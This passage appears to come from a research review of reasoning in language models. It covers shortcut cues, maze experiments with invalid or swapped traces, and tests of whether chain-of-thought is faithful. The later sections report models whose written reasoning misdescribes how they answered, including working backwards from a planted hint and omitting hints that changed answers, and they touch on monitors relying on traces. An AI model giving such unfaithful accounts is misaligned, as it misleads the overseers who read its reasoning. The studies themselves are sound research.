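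Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, went back to the same generators with better data and much deeper networks. They studied whether a model can deduce *implicitly*, meaning it answers at once without writing steps. They distinguish superficial cues, such as counts of words or rules, from structural cues, which a model has to compute before it can use, such as the shape of the network of rules.

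To break the link between these cues and the answer, Vompa and Tammet made a near-copy of each puzzle with the opposite answer. They made provable puzzles unprovable by removing rules or facts until the proof failed, then adding others that didn't create a new proof, to keep the counts similar. They made unprovable puzzles provable by adding one rule that completed a proof and deleting another with the same conclusion. The correlation between the number of rules and provability was 0.28 in the original puzzles, −0.25 in the altered ones and 0.02 in the two sets combined. The correlation for the number of times the queried statement appeared fell from 0.43 to 0.08. They also corrected an imbalance in earlier data sets, where unprovable puzzles tended to run out of new conclusions after fewer rounds, so a model could treat complexity as a sign of truth. They acknowledge that more complicated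 structural cues may remain.

Removing the cues from the training puzzles did not reliably improve accuracy by itself. Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer models on rules-first puzzles and tested them on answers-first ones of similar size. Removing the cues raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 percentage points when the training also included written derivations. Without derivations, the effect was −0.6 points, give or take 7.8. They suggest that a model that had relied on the cues had nothing left to learn from once they were gone. On puzzles both larger and deeper than any in training, though, removing the cues raised accuracy by 7.8 points with or without derivations.

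Depth mattered more. As the number of layers rose from 8 to 128, direct answers caught up with answers given after a written derivation, but only on puzzles that needed no more than the six rounds seen in training. On longer puzzles, the models still did better when they wrote out the steps.

Vompa and Tammet also looked inside the networks, which makes their study more informative about reasoning than an accuracy score. They checked whether a simple linear test on the model's internal states could identify which intermediate statements were provable. The test was more accurate in deeper networks, as one would expect if the layers were carrying out something like round-by-round deduction. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer, and the researchers found signs that a model may learn more than one procedure. A person also couldn't check any such reasoning, because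 in this mode the model doesn't write out its steps.

### Interventions against known cues

Three studies from 2026 test ways to stop language models from using a particular cue. They differ considerably in how much of the models' reasoning they examine.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, report a reasoning score alongside accuracy. Their method, SART, looks at the change to the model's weights that each training example calls for. It treats an example as suspicious if this change points away from what would help on a separate validation set, or if it comes mostly from the answer and not from the steps before it. The suspicion score is

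S = max(0, 0.3 − alignment) + max(0, answer share − 0.5)

and the example's weight in training is e^(−3S). An example with an alignment of −0.1 and an answer share of 0.8 has S = 0.7, so it counts for only about 12% of its normal weight. SART also edits the direction of the suspicious changes. One of these edits is puzzling, because when a change agrees only weakly with the validation set, the published formula removes the part that agrees.

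The test used three artificial tasks and a tiny model with 3.2 million parameters. In the arithmetic task, the model had to say whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. For 7 and 1, the shortcut gives yes, but the correct answer is no. In training, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% followed the true one. The shortcut gave the right answer on half the test problems, called "clean", and the wrong answer on the other half, called "perturbed".

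| Training method, arithmetic task | Clean | Perturbed | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.6% | 3.2% | 77.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.8% | 48.0% | 86.8% |
| IRM | 85.4% | 44.2% | 85.4% |
| SART | 98.0% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

Averaged over the three tasks, SART raised perturbed accuracy from 19.4% to 87.9%, while Group DRO reached 36.0% and IRM 34.4%. SART had an important advantage in its 500 validation problems, which all followed the true rule. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut would struggle to assemble such a set.

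The reasoning score adds little. Cao and colleagues report "reasoning consistency" without defining it, and on the arithmetic task it equals clean accuracy to the decimal for every method. On a task about cause and effect, the score differs from accuracy. SART got 90.2% of the clean problems right but scored 71.2% for reasoning. That might mean its reasoning was weaker than its answers, but we can't tell without a definition, so the experiment shows only that the answers are robust.

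Yang and colleagues studied which tool a model chooses on the way to its answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, on 500 factual questions that call for a web search and 500 mathematics problems that call for running code. They added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a made-up source tag reading WEB_INDEX_742. Then they added the same tag to mathematics problems to see whether the model would search the web.

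It often did. On school-level word problems, the trained model searched at a rate of 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so scoring only the answers would have missed the problem. Other cues reduced accuracy more. With an instruction to put the final answer between tags, accuracy on the word problems was 81.6%, compared with 93.4% without it.

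The habit depended on how reliable the cue had been in training. With the instruction about tags as the cue, needless searches on a harder set of problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the cued training examples were search questions, but did not rise when 70% were. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Placing cues that suggested programming on the mathematics problems led to little needless use of code on factual questions. The model had barely improved at mathematics during training, and the researchers think a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. If so, a more capable model could be more prone to this kind of shortcut.

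Yang and colleagues fixed this by also scoring the model's decisions to call a tool. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary. The first model earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for each unnecessary call. Needless searches on the mathematics tests fell to 0.3% or less, with no general loss of accuracy. This is closer to a test of reasoning than SART's evaluation, since it covers a step as well as the answer. But a needless search is wasteful rather than false, and Yang and colleagues did not check whether the text the model wrote was valid.

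*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did examine the written reasoning. It tested five open-weight reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with an irrelevant statement added. In the problem about Ana's notebooks, such a statement might be that her sister already owns two. The right answer stays the same, but the models' average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 53.7%.

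SWEET changes a model's weights without any further training. The researchers took 20 problems that the model solved in the original form but got wrong with the distraction, and compared its internal activity in the two cases. They did this in two ways. One comparison held the written reasoning fixed and looked at the points where the distraction most changed the model's next word. The other averaged over whole solutions that the model had written separately for each version. Each gave a direction d in the space of the model's internal states, scaled to length 1. They then found the parts of the network that pushed the states along d and replaced their output weights W with

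W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

which removes whatever those parts contributed along d and leaves the rest alone.

The edited models averaged 65.5% on the distracting problems and 67.2% on the originals. An AI judge compared solutions to the same problem from before and after the edit, in both orders. It found that the edited model used the irrelevant statement less in 52.8% of pairs and more in 3.4%. The edit based on the first comparison, applied alone, cut the share of solutions that repeated wording from the distraction by 77.5%.

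This is some evidence that robustness and reasoning improved together. But ignoring a distraction is only one part of valid reasoning, and a solution can leave out Ana's sister and still contain a multiplication error. Much of the gain may also have a simpler cause, reduced overthinking. The distraction tended to make the models doubt and restart workable solutions. SEAL, a method that only reduces such overthinking, raised accuracy on the distracting problems to 62.7%, a gain about three quarters as large as SWEET's.

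### Stable answers, unstable explanations

The balloon problem in which a model answered 16 and then calculated 18 came from a larger experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Their method, MATCHA, either inserts carefully chosen stray text, as in that example, or slightly changes the model's numerical representation of the question without changing the wording. An AI judge then decides whether the new explanation is wrong.

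They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on single-step arithmetic, multi-step word problems and commonsense questions. Of the questions a model had originally answered correctly, stray text left the answer right but made the explanation wrong in 3.7% to 13.7%, depending on the model. With shifted representations, the range was 5.8% to 15.2%. These percentages include questions where the answer changed, so they understate how often a correct answer came with a wrong explanation. For Llama-3-8B, stray text left both the answer and explanation right in 56.1% of cases, made only the explanation wrong in 13.7%, and changed the answer in 30.2%. Among the answers that stayed right, about one in five had a wrong explanation, compared with about one in sixteen for Qwen 2.5-7B.

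Some of the errors were obvious, such as an explanation in which the model wrote that 20 divided by 3 is 5, and another in which it brought in trees that the question never mentioned. The stray text didn't have to be chosen very carefully. On the multi-step problems, random insertions spoiled the explanation but not the answer in 10.0% of cases for Llama-3-8B, compared with 14.7% for MATCHA's optimised insertions.

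Because the models had to answer before explaining, the figures don't apply to reasoning models, which work through a problem first. This order also made the multi-step problems very hard. Llama-3-8B got only 16.1% of them right to begin with, so the results for that set come from the few problems it could answer without working through them first. Still, a developer who selects or trains a model for stable answers under such changes would not be selecting for stable explanations.

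### Training on human reasons

Teaching a model the right reasons might make its answers robust, even if robustness alone doesn't make its reasoning valid. Researchers have pursued this idea since at least 2017, when *Right for the Right Reasons*, by Ross and colleagues, introduced a method that penalised a model for basing its decisions on parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant. Later researchers often had people highlight the words that justify a label, then trained the model to base its decision on the same words.

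In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a language model on pairs of sentences to predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One part of their system picked out the most important words and another predicted the label. The training rewarded correct labels, agreement with human highlights, and predictions that actually depended on the chosen words. They compared this with training the same system on labels alone.

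| Test | Labels only | With human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human highlights (F1, 1 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy, same source as training | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy, wider range of texts (MNLI) | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy, sentences written to defeat shortcuts (HANS) | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy, texts edited so that the label changes | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Accuracy, 50 texts the researchers annotated themselves | 76.0% | 78.0% |

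The highlights became much more like those people make, while accuracy stayed about the same. It fell by up to one point on the larger out-of-distribution tests and rose by two on the smallest, where two points amount to a single example. The new highlights also better reflected what the model used to make its predictions. On HANS, when the researchers gave the model only its highlighted words, its confidence in the correct label fell much less than that of the model trained on labels alone. The model relied more on the words that people consider relevant, but it did no better on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

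A likely reason is that a highlight shows which words matter but not how they bear on the answer. A person would highlight the same words in "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that looks only at shared words would also use those words, but would wrongly conclude that one sentence implies the other. HANS consists of misleading pairs like this. The system's highlights also agreed fairly well with human ones when its label was wrong, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.80 when the label was right, so sensible highlights were a poor sign that the model had understood the sentences.

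A full derivation includes the information that highlights leave out. In their recent deduction experiments, Vompa and Tammet tested whether training on derivations makes answers more robust. They trained some of their models to produce both a direct answer and a derivation for each example. The models couldn't use the derivation when producing the direct answer, so that answer could improve only if learning to write the steps had changed the network as a whole. On puzzles from the unfamiliar generator, training on derivations raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 points, more than twice as much as removing the cues did. On puzzles both larger and deeper than those in training, the difference was only 0.6 points, within the margin of error. The derivations came from a logic solver and contained no mistakes, so the result supports training on valid steps. It is less clear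 that explanations written by people would work as well.

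## Can a model generalise well while writing invalid reasoning?

Vompa and Tammet's models answered unfamiliar puzzles better after training on correct derivations, but that doesn't establish whether the steps had to be correct. Subbarao Kambhampati's group examined this question with mazes, comparing a model trained on correct steps with one trained on wrong steps, in experiments it first reported in 2025 and later revised. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the results to argue that people should not read a model's intermediate text as a record of thought.

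### Checking a search step by step

A program can check every step of a maze search, so the researchers didn't have to judge whether a trace sounded sensible. Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with walls, a start and a goal. The researchers solved the mazes with A* ("A star"), a search algorithm from 1968 that keeps two lists. The *open list* holds cells it has reached but not yet explored, and the *closed list* holds cells it has explored. For each cell, A* also records g, the length of the path to it from the start, and h, an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. At each step, A* moves the open cell with the lowest g + h to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. The search ends when the goal moves to the closed list.

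In the trace, "create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. Each word is followed by the cell's two coordinates, then g and h, each marked with a c. Suppose a maze is three cells wide and two high, with the start at the bottom left (0, 0), the goal at the bottom right (2, 0), and a wall in the cell between them. A model might write the following trace.

| Trace | Meaning | Checker |
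|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | puts the start on the open list | legal |
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | explores the start | legal |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | reaches the cell above the start | legal |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | explores that cell | legal |
| close 1 1 c2 c2 | explores a cell that is not on the open list | illegal |
| create 2 1 c3 c1, close 2 1 c3 c1 | reaches and explores the top right cell | trace already invalid |
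| create 2 0 c4 c0, close 2 0 c4 c0 | reaches and explores the goal | trace already invalid |

The model closed cell (1, 1) without first creating it. If it then answers "up, right, right, down", the path is correct but the trace is invalid. The checker finds such errors by keeping its own copy of both lists as it reads. It also rejects malformed text, moves into walls or to cells that aren't adjacent, cells closed twice, traces that never close the goal, and traces that lead to a different path from the one the model gives. It does not test whether the path is the shortest. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever the task allows them.

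### Right paths after the wrong trace

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, only on mazes. Each training set had 500,000 mazes with their correct paths. One set contained nothing else. A second also included the correct A* trace before each path. A third used *swapped* traces, which came from other mazes in the set. A swapped trace has the right form but describes a search through different walls, from a different start to a different goal.

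The tests used 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. The Wilson, Kruskal and DFS generators, named after their algorithms, build networks of corridors. The Drunkard generator carves out cave-like spaces by a random walk, and the Searchformer generator, named after an earlier maze-solving model, places walls at random. The researchers trained one family of models on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes each model solved.

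| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Caves | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer | correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer | swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

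The models trained on correct traces mostly wrote valid ones when they found the right path. When the Wilson model found the right path, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time on Wilson mazes and 92.0% of the time on DFS mazes. For the Searchformer model, the share was between 81% and 93% on all five maze types. The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, as expected, since they had learned to write about some other maze. Surprisingly, they still solved mazes about as well as the models trained on correct traces, or much better.

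The advantage on caves held in other training runs. With different starting weights, the swapped Searchformer model solved 87.8% of the caves, compared with 66.3% for the model trained on correct traces. With a different shuffle of the traces, the swapped model solved 92.5%.

One model solved 95.4% of mazes of an unfamiliar kind without producing a single valid trace, so valid reasoning is not necessary for generalisation in this setting. The result does not extend to every kind of maze, since the swapped Wilson model solved almost none of the Searchformer mazes. Correct traces still helped on Wilson mazes, where they raised accuracy from 10.0% to 79.9%.

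The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy dipped as they added swapped traces, then rose again as the share of swapped traces neared 100%. They concluded that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning. A model trained on a mixture may do worse because the trace helps predict the answer in some examples but not in others.

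### Reinforcement learning on correct paths

The researchers then trained their models further with outcome rewards, using GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. The swapped Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it still produced no valid traces. The accuracy of the Wilson model with correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct paths still came with a valid trace.

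The Searchformer model with correct traces changed much more.

| Test mazes | Solved, before | Solved, after | Valid traces among solved, before | Valid traces among solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 63.7% | 89.0% | 52.1% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 68.8% | 93.0% | 49.9% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 27.9% | 85.4% | 50.5% |
| Caves | 62.1% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 45.7% |
| Searchformer | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |

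On Searchformer mazes, the share with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% (56.2% × 81.1%) before reinforcement learning to about 39% after it, so the model did not simply keep its valid solutions and add new ones with faulty traces. Over all five test sets, malformed traces fell from 31% to 22% of the model's output, but traces whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%.

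Outcome rewards can therefore erode valid reasoning, but the Wilson model shows that they don't always. Whether they favour valid reasoning under any conditions is a separate theoretical question.

### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling this intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking" gives people false confidence and leads researchers to pursue the wrong questions. They claim that traces don't need a readable meaning, and that where traces have one, it may be an accident, left over from the human reasoning in the training data. Their claim excludes explanations written after the answer and instructions that a model sends to other software, since those have to make sense outside the model.

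DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha" in its model's traces as a sign of sudden insight. For a person, "aha" marks a change of mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the only thing that changes for the model is that its text now contains one more word. This objection is weaker than it looks, because one word can alter everything the model writes next. It does show that the word alone is not evidence of insight.

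They also object to treating a longer trace as a sign of harder thinking, because trace length in their tests reflected how unfamiliar a problem was more than how hard it was. On Wilson mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of work A* needed. On Searchformer mazes, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers removed the walls, so that A* needed hardly any search, the model found the path in 5 cases out of 100 and often wrote until it ran out of space.

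If the text has no reliable meaning, something else must explain why it helps. Kambhampati and colleagues propose, as a speculation, that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

A need not make sense to a person to meet this condition. Some meaningless strings are known to change a model's behaviour, such as those that get around its safety training. On this view, training teaches the model to find a useful A for each task, perhaps one that makes the problem resemble those it was trained on.

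Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give a more definite account of how text can help without explaining anything. They describe solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write what you needed to continue, leave out many calculations, and perhaps use a private code, so someone else could easily misunderstand the board.

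Their example of a code uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the ones before it. A program that computes them might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another might add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it, so it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The second list is just as useful to its program, though a reader who didn't know about the added 10 would think every number was wrong. A swapped trace could conceivably contain such a code, but the maze experiments did not test for one.

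For cases that require trust, Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution and ignoring the trace. This makes sense for mazes, because anyone can follow a path and see whether it hits a wall. It helps less in fields such as medicine, where an answer is often hard to check.

### How much one illegal step matters

The maze checker rejects a whole trace for a single error, and the traces are long. Their length is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A create or close step takes five tokens, so a trace of 3,000 tokens has about 600 steps. If a model had a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, only about 55% of such traces (0.999^600) would be valid. The other 45% would be invalid, even though the model would get only one step in a thousand wrong on average.

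But length does not explain all the errors. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on Wilson mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on longer searches.

| Length of the A* trace, in tokens | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
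| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Validity fell from 87.9% for traces of familiar length to 62% and 52% for the two longer groups. If the traces of familiar length averaged 2,250 tokens and the model made errors at a constant rate, validity would have fallen only to about 81% and 78%, so the steps themselves became less reliable outside the training range.

The strictness of the checker makes the correct-trace models' reasoning look worse than it was. Their traces were often nearly right, and a person might accept many of them after fixing a small mistake. The strictness doesn't have this effect on the swapped models, because their traces described the wrong maze from the beginning.

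### Does the text matter, or only the extra computation?

A language model runs its network once for each token it writes. A trace of several thousand tokens therefore gives it a lot of computation before it has to output a path, even if the trace is about a different maze. If the extra computation is what helps, the swapped models could be finding the path by some legitimate method inside the network while writing irrelevant text. Their traces would be invalid, but that would not tell us whether the method was valid.

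Meaningless text can make large models more accurate. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) inserted filler between the question and the answer. On a task that involved adding two facts, 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised a Kimi model's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help. When Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

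But filler such as a row of dots cannot record an intermediate result for later use. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that length alone did little for models that write ordinary solutions. They sampled many solutions to the same question from each of 25 models and paired shorter ones with longer ones that followed the same plan. Among 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition mathematics problems were 0.5 percentage points less accurate. Where longer solutions helped, they tended to contain more checking. In a second experiment, they rewrote solutions at different lengths and blanked out the numbers. The wordier versions improved the models' answers, but filler of the same length produced none of that improvement.

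These results don't settle what happened in the mazes, where the models were trained only on traces and paths. The three training conditions can't settle it either, because none used filler of the same length as a trace. Something about the swapped traces did help, since the model trained on them solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes and the answers-only model solved 10.0%.

### The same test in arithmetic

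*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, and it comes partly from the same group, since Kambhampati was a co-author. The researchers repeated the swap on computer-generated word problems. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems needing up to 23. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Zero is a common answer, so a model that always answers zero gets about 15% right.

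Besides swapping traces, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the first 10% or 30% of the sentences in correct traces and left the rest readable.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
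| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here, the model that wrote swapped traces did slightly worse than one that answered at once, and on harder problems it did about as well as always answering zero. Its 81.7% came mostly from short problems, which it could solve without any trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those on mazes because the tests require different things. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer word problem needs more calculations one after another. A model can do only a limited number of these in a single run of its network, so to do more it needs to write down results that it can use.

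The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful and still fail every check. The model trained with 10% scrambling wrote no valid traces, yet it performed as well as the model trained on correct ones. However, most of each trace was still a normal derivation, and the scrambled block kept the original names and numbers. An all-or-nothing check fails both these traces and traces about a different problem, even though the scrambled traces kept nearly all the accuracy and the unrelated ones kept none of the benefit.

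Even the model trained only on correct traces used invalid reasoning in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. In one sample problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, which are parts of the gut. To count a manatee's organs, the model should add the glands and the ilea. If it added the manatees and the ilea instead, the step would be invalid but the total would be the same, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

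Such luck explains many of the cases. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. In 352, the trace was malformed, and in 353 the model had used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value or that a later step multiplied by zero. These are mostly ordinary slips that happened not to change the answer, so they don't show that the model answers without depending on its trace. With only 23 possible values, such coincidences are also much more common than in normal arithmetic.

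The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with traces that look well planned. Models trained on these problems usually calculate only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. This behaviour came largely from the training examples. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations left out everything unnecessary, compared with 99.9% for the usual model.

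### Pretrained models

All of these models were small and were trained on only one task. Kambhampati's group also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that was already trained on a large body of text. They used 50,000 Wilson mazes and wrote the A* steps as English sentences.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Caves | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
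| Answers only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers consider this largely consistent with their small-model results, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the model without fine-tuning. But a fairer comparison is with the model trained on answers only, and against that model, swapped traces brought no real gain on any type of maze and a large loss on caves. Correct traces gave the best results on four of the five types, with a lead of more than 20 points on DFS mazes. When the model trained on correct traces solved a maze with corridors, its trace was always valid, but on caves only 33.7% of its correct paths had a valid trace. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may already have been trained on maze problems and needed only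 to learn the answer format.

The strongest result from the small models, that training on irrelevant traces can beat training on correct ones, did not carry over to the one pretrained model tested on the same task. But Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result in question answering, where Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed those fine-tuned on correct traces with correct answers.

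Other researchers have fine-tuned pretrained models on traces that lead to wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained separate models on 22,222 mathematics traces with correct final answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The wrong-answer traces produced most of the improvement that the correct ones did, and the pattern also held for science and coding. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), wrong-answer traces written by a stronger model improved a weaker one more than solutions written by people. The paper's explanation is that text from a similar model is closer to what the weaker model would write anyway. Neither result implies that the steps could have been irrelevant, because a solution can be valid until its last line, and a model could still learn a good deal of valid reasoning from it.

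None of this shows that large models' traces are meaningless. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest systems. William Merrill, who co-wrote a 2024 study of filler tokens, made the more modest claim that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

Researchers can use formal proofs to test larger models without artificial traces. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether statements were provable, and replayed samples of their traces in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The models often gave the right verdict without a correct trace, especially on two of the problem families. But one trace failed only because of an illegal step in an attempt the model later abandoned. The trace ended with a valid proof that a mathematician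 would have accepted.

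## Does the written reasoning describe how the model reached its answer?

Even a proof that passes Lean doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model can get an answer from a shortcut and then write an acceptable derivation for it, as in the solution to Ana's problem where the answer of 8 came from a hint. Someone who takes such a derivation as a sign that the model can solve similar problems may be wrong when the next one comes without a hint.

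To find out whether a trace is faithful, researchers have to look inside the network, or change the question or the trace and see what happens to the answer, because reading the trace more carefully can't settle it.

### Unfamiliar methods and false reports

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned modular addition, where only remainders count. The network treats numbers as angles, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is a turn of 240 degrees and 7 is a turn of 210. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, so the hand points to 3, which is 15 minus 12. The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them using identities such as

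cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The right answer scores highest because its gap is zero. Neighbouring answers score almost as well, so the network uses several clocks that run at different speeds and adds their scores.

The network could add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training. Its method is valid because it rests on identities taught in school, though few people would add this way. Larger models seem to do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by a version of the clock method.

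In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, does addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another part used something like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The method is valid as long as the estimate is close enough. If the sum must lie between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1.

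The model used an unusual but sound method and then explained it falsely. If it had written "about 92, and it ends in 5, so 95", the explanation would have been faithful, and most readers would have accepted it after a moment's thought. The explanation it gave, about carrying, is also a valid derivation of 95, so checking the steps would not show that the model had done something else. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately.

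Since the model gave this explanation after its answer, the example doesn't show that traces written before an answer are false. Another test of the same model comes closer to showing this. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. The researchers could see inside the network that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would produce the suggested answer. According to the newsletter article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, when the same problem had no suggested answer, the model described using a calculator in its trace but had actually guessed.

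### Hints that the trace leaves out

Tracing a network's calculations is slow, so most tests of faithfulness look only at inputs and outputs. In the most common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful written reasoning should mention the hint. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

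In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The 498 multiple-choice questions ranged from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science. The study used six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five were pieces of text: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note on what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The sixth put the suggested answer first in the list of options.

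The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the traces for these answers as showing that the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any trace containing certain telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the hint, looser method |
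|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost double the figure from Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated in the meantime, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether models have become more faithful. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than the older ones, and size made little difference.

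The two ways of judging differ most on the professor's opinion. By the looser method, 97.3% of traces acknowledged it, but by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, only 53.9% did. This suggests that models often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as their reason. Such a mention may be enough to alert someone monitoring the model, but it isn't a faithful account of what caused the answer.

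Hint tests can also make models look less faithful than they are, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that a model may switch to the suggested option by chance, in which case there is no influence to report. The hint about an earlier conversation had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%, and also changed the fewest answers of the five text hints, 650 in nearly 6,000 attempts. Reordering the options moved only 186 answers to the target, so chance probably explains some of the 650 but not most.

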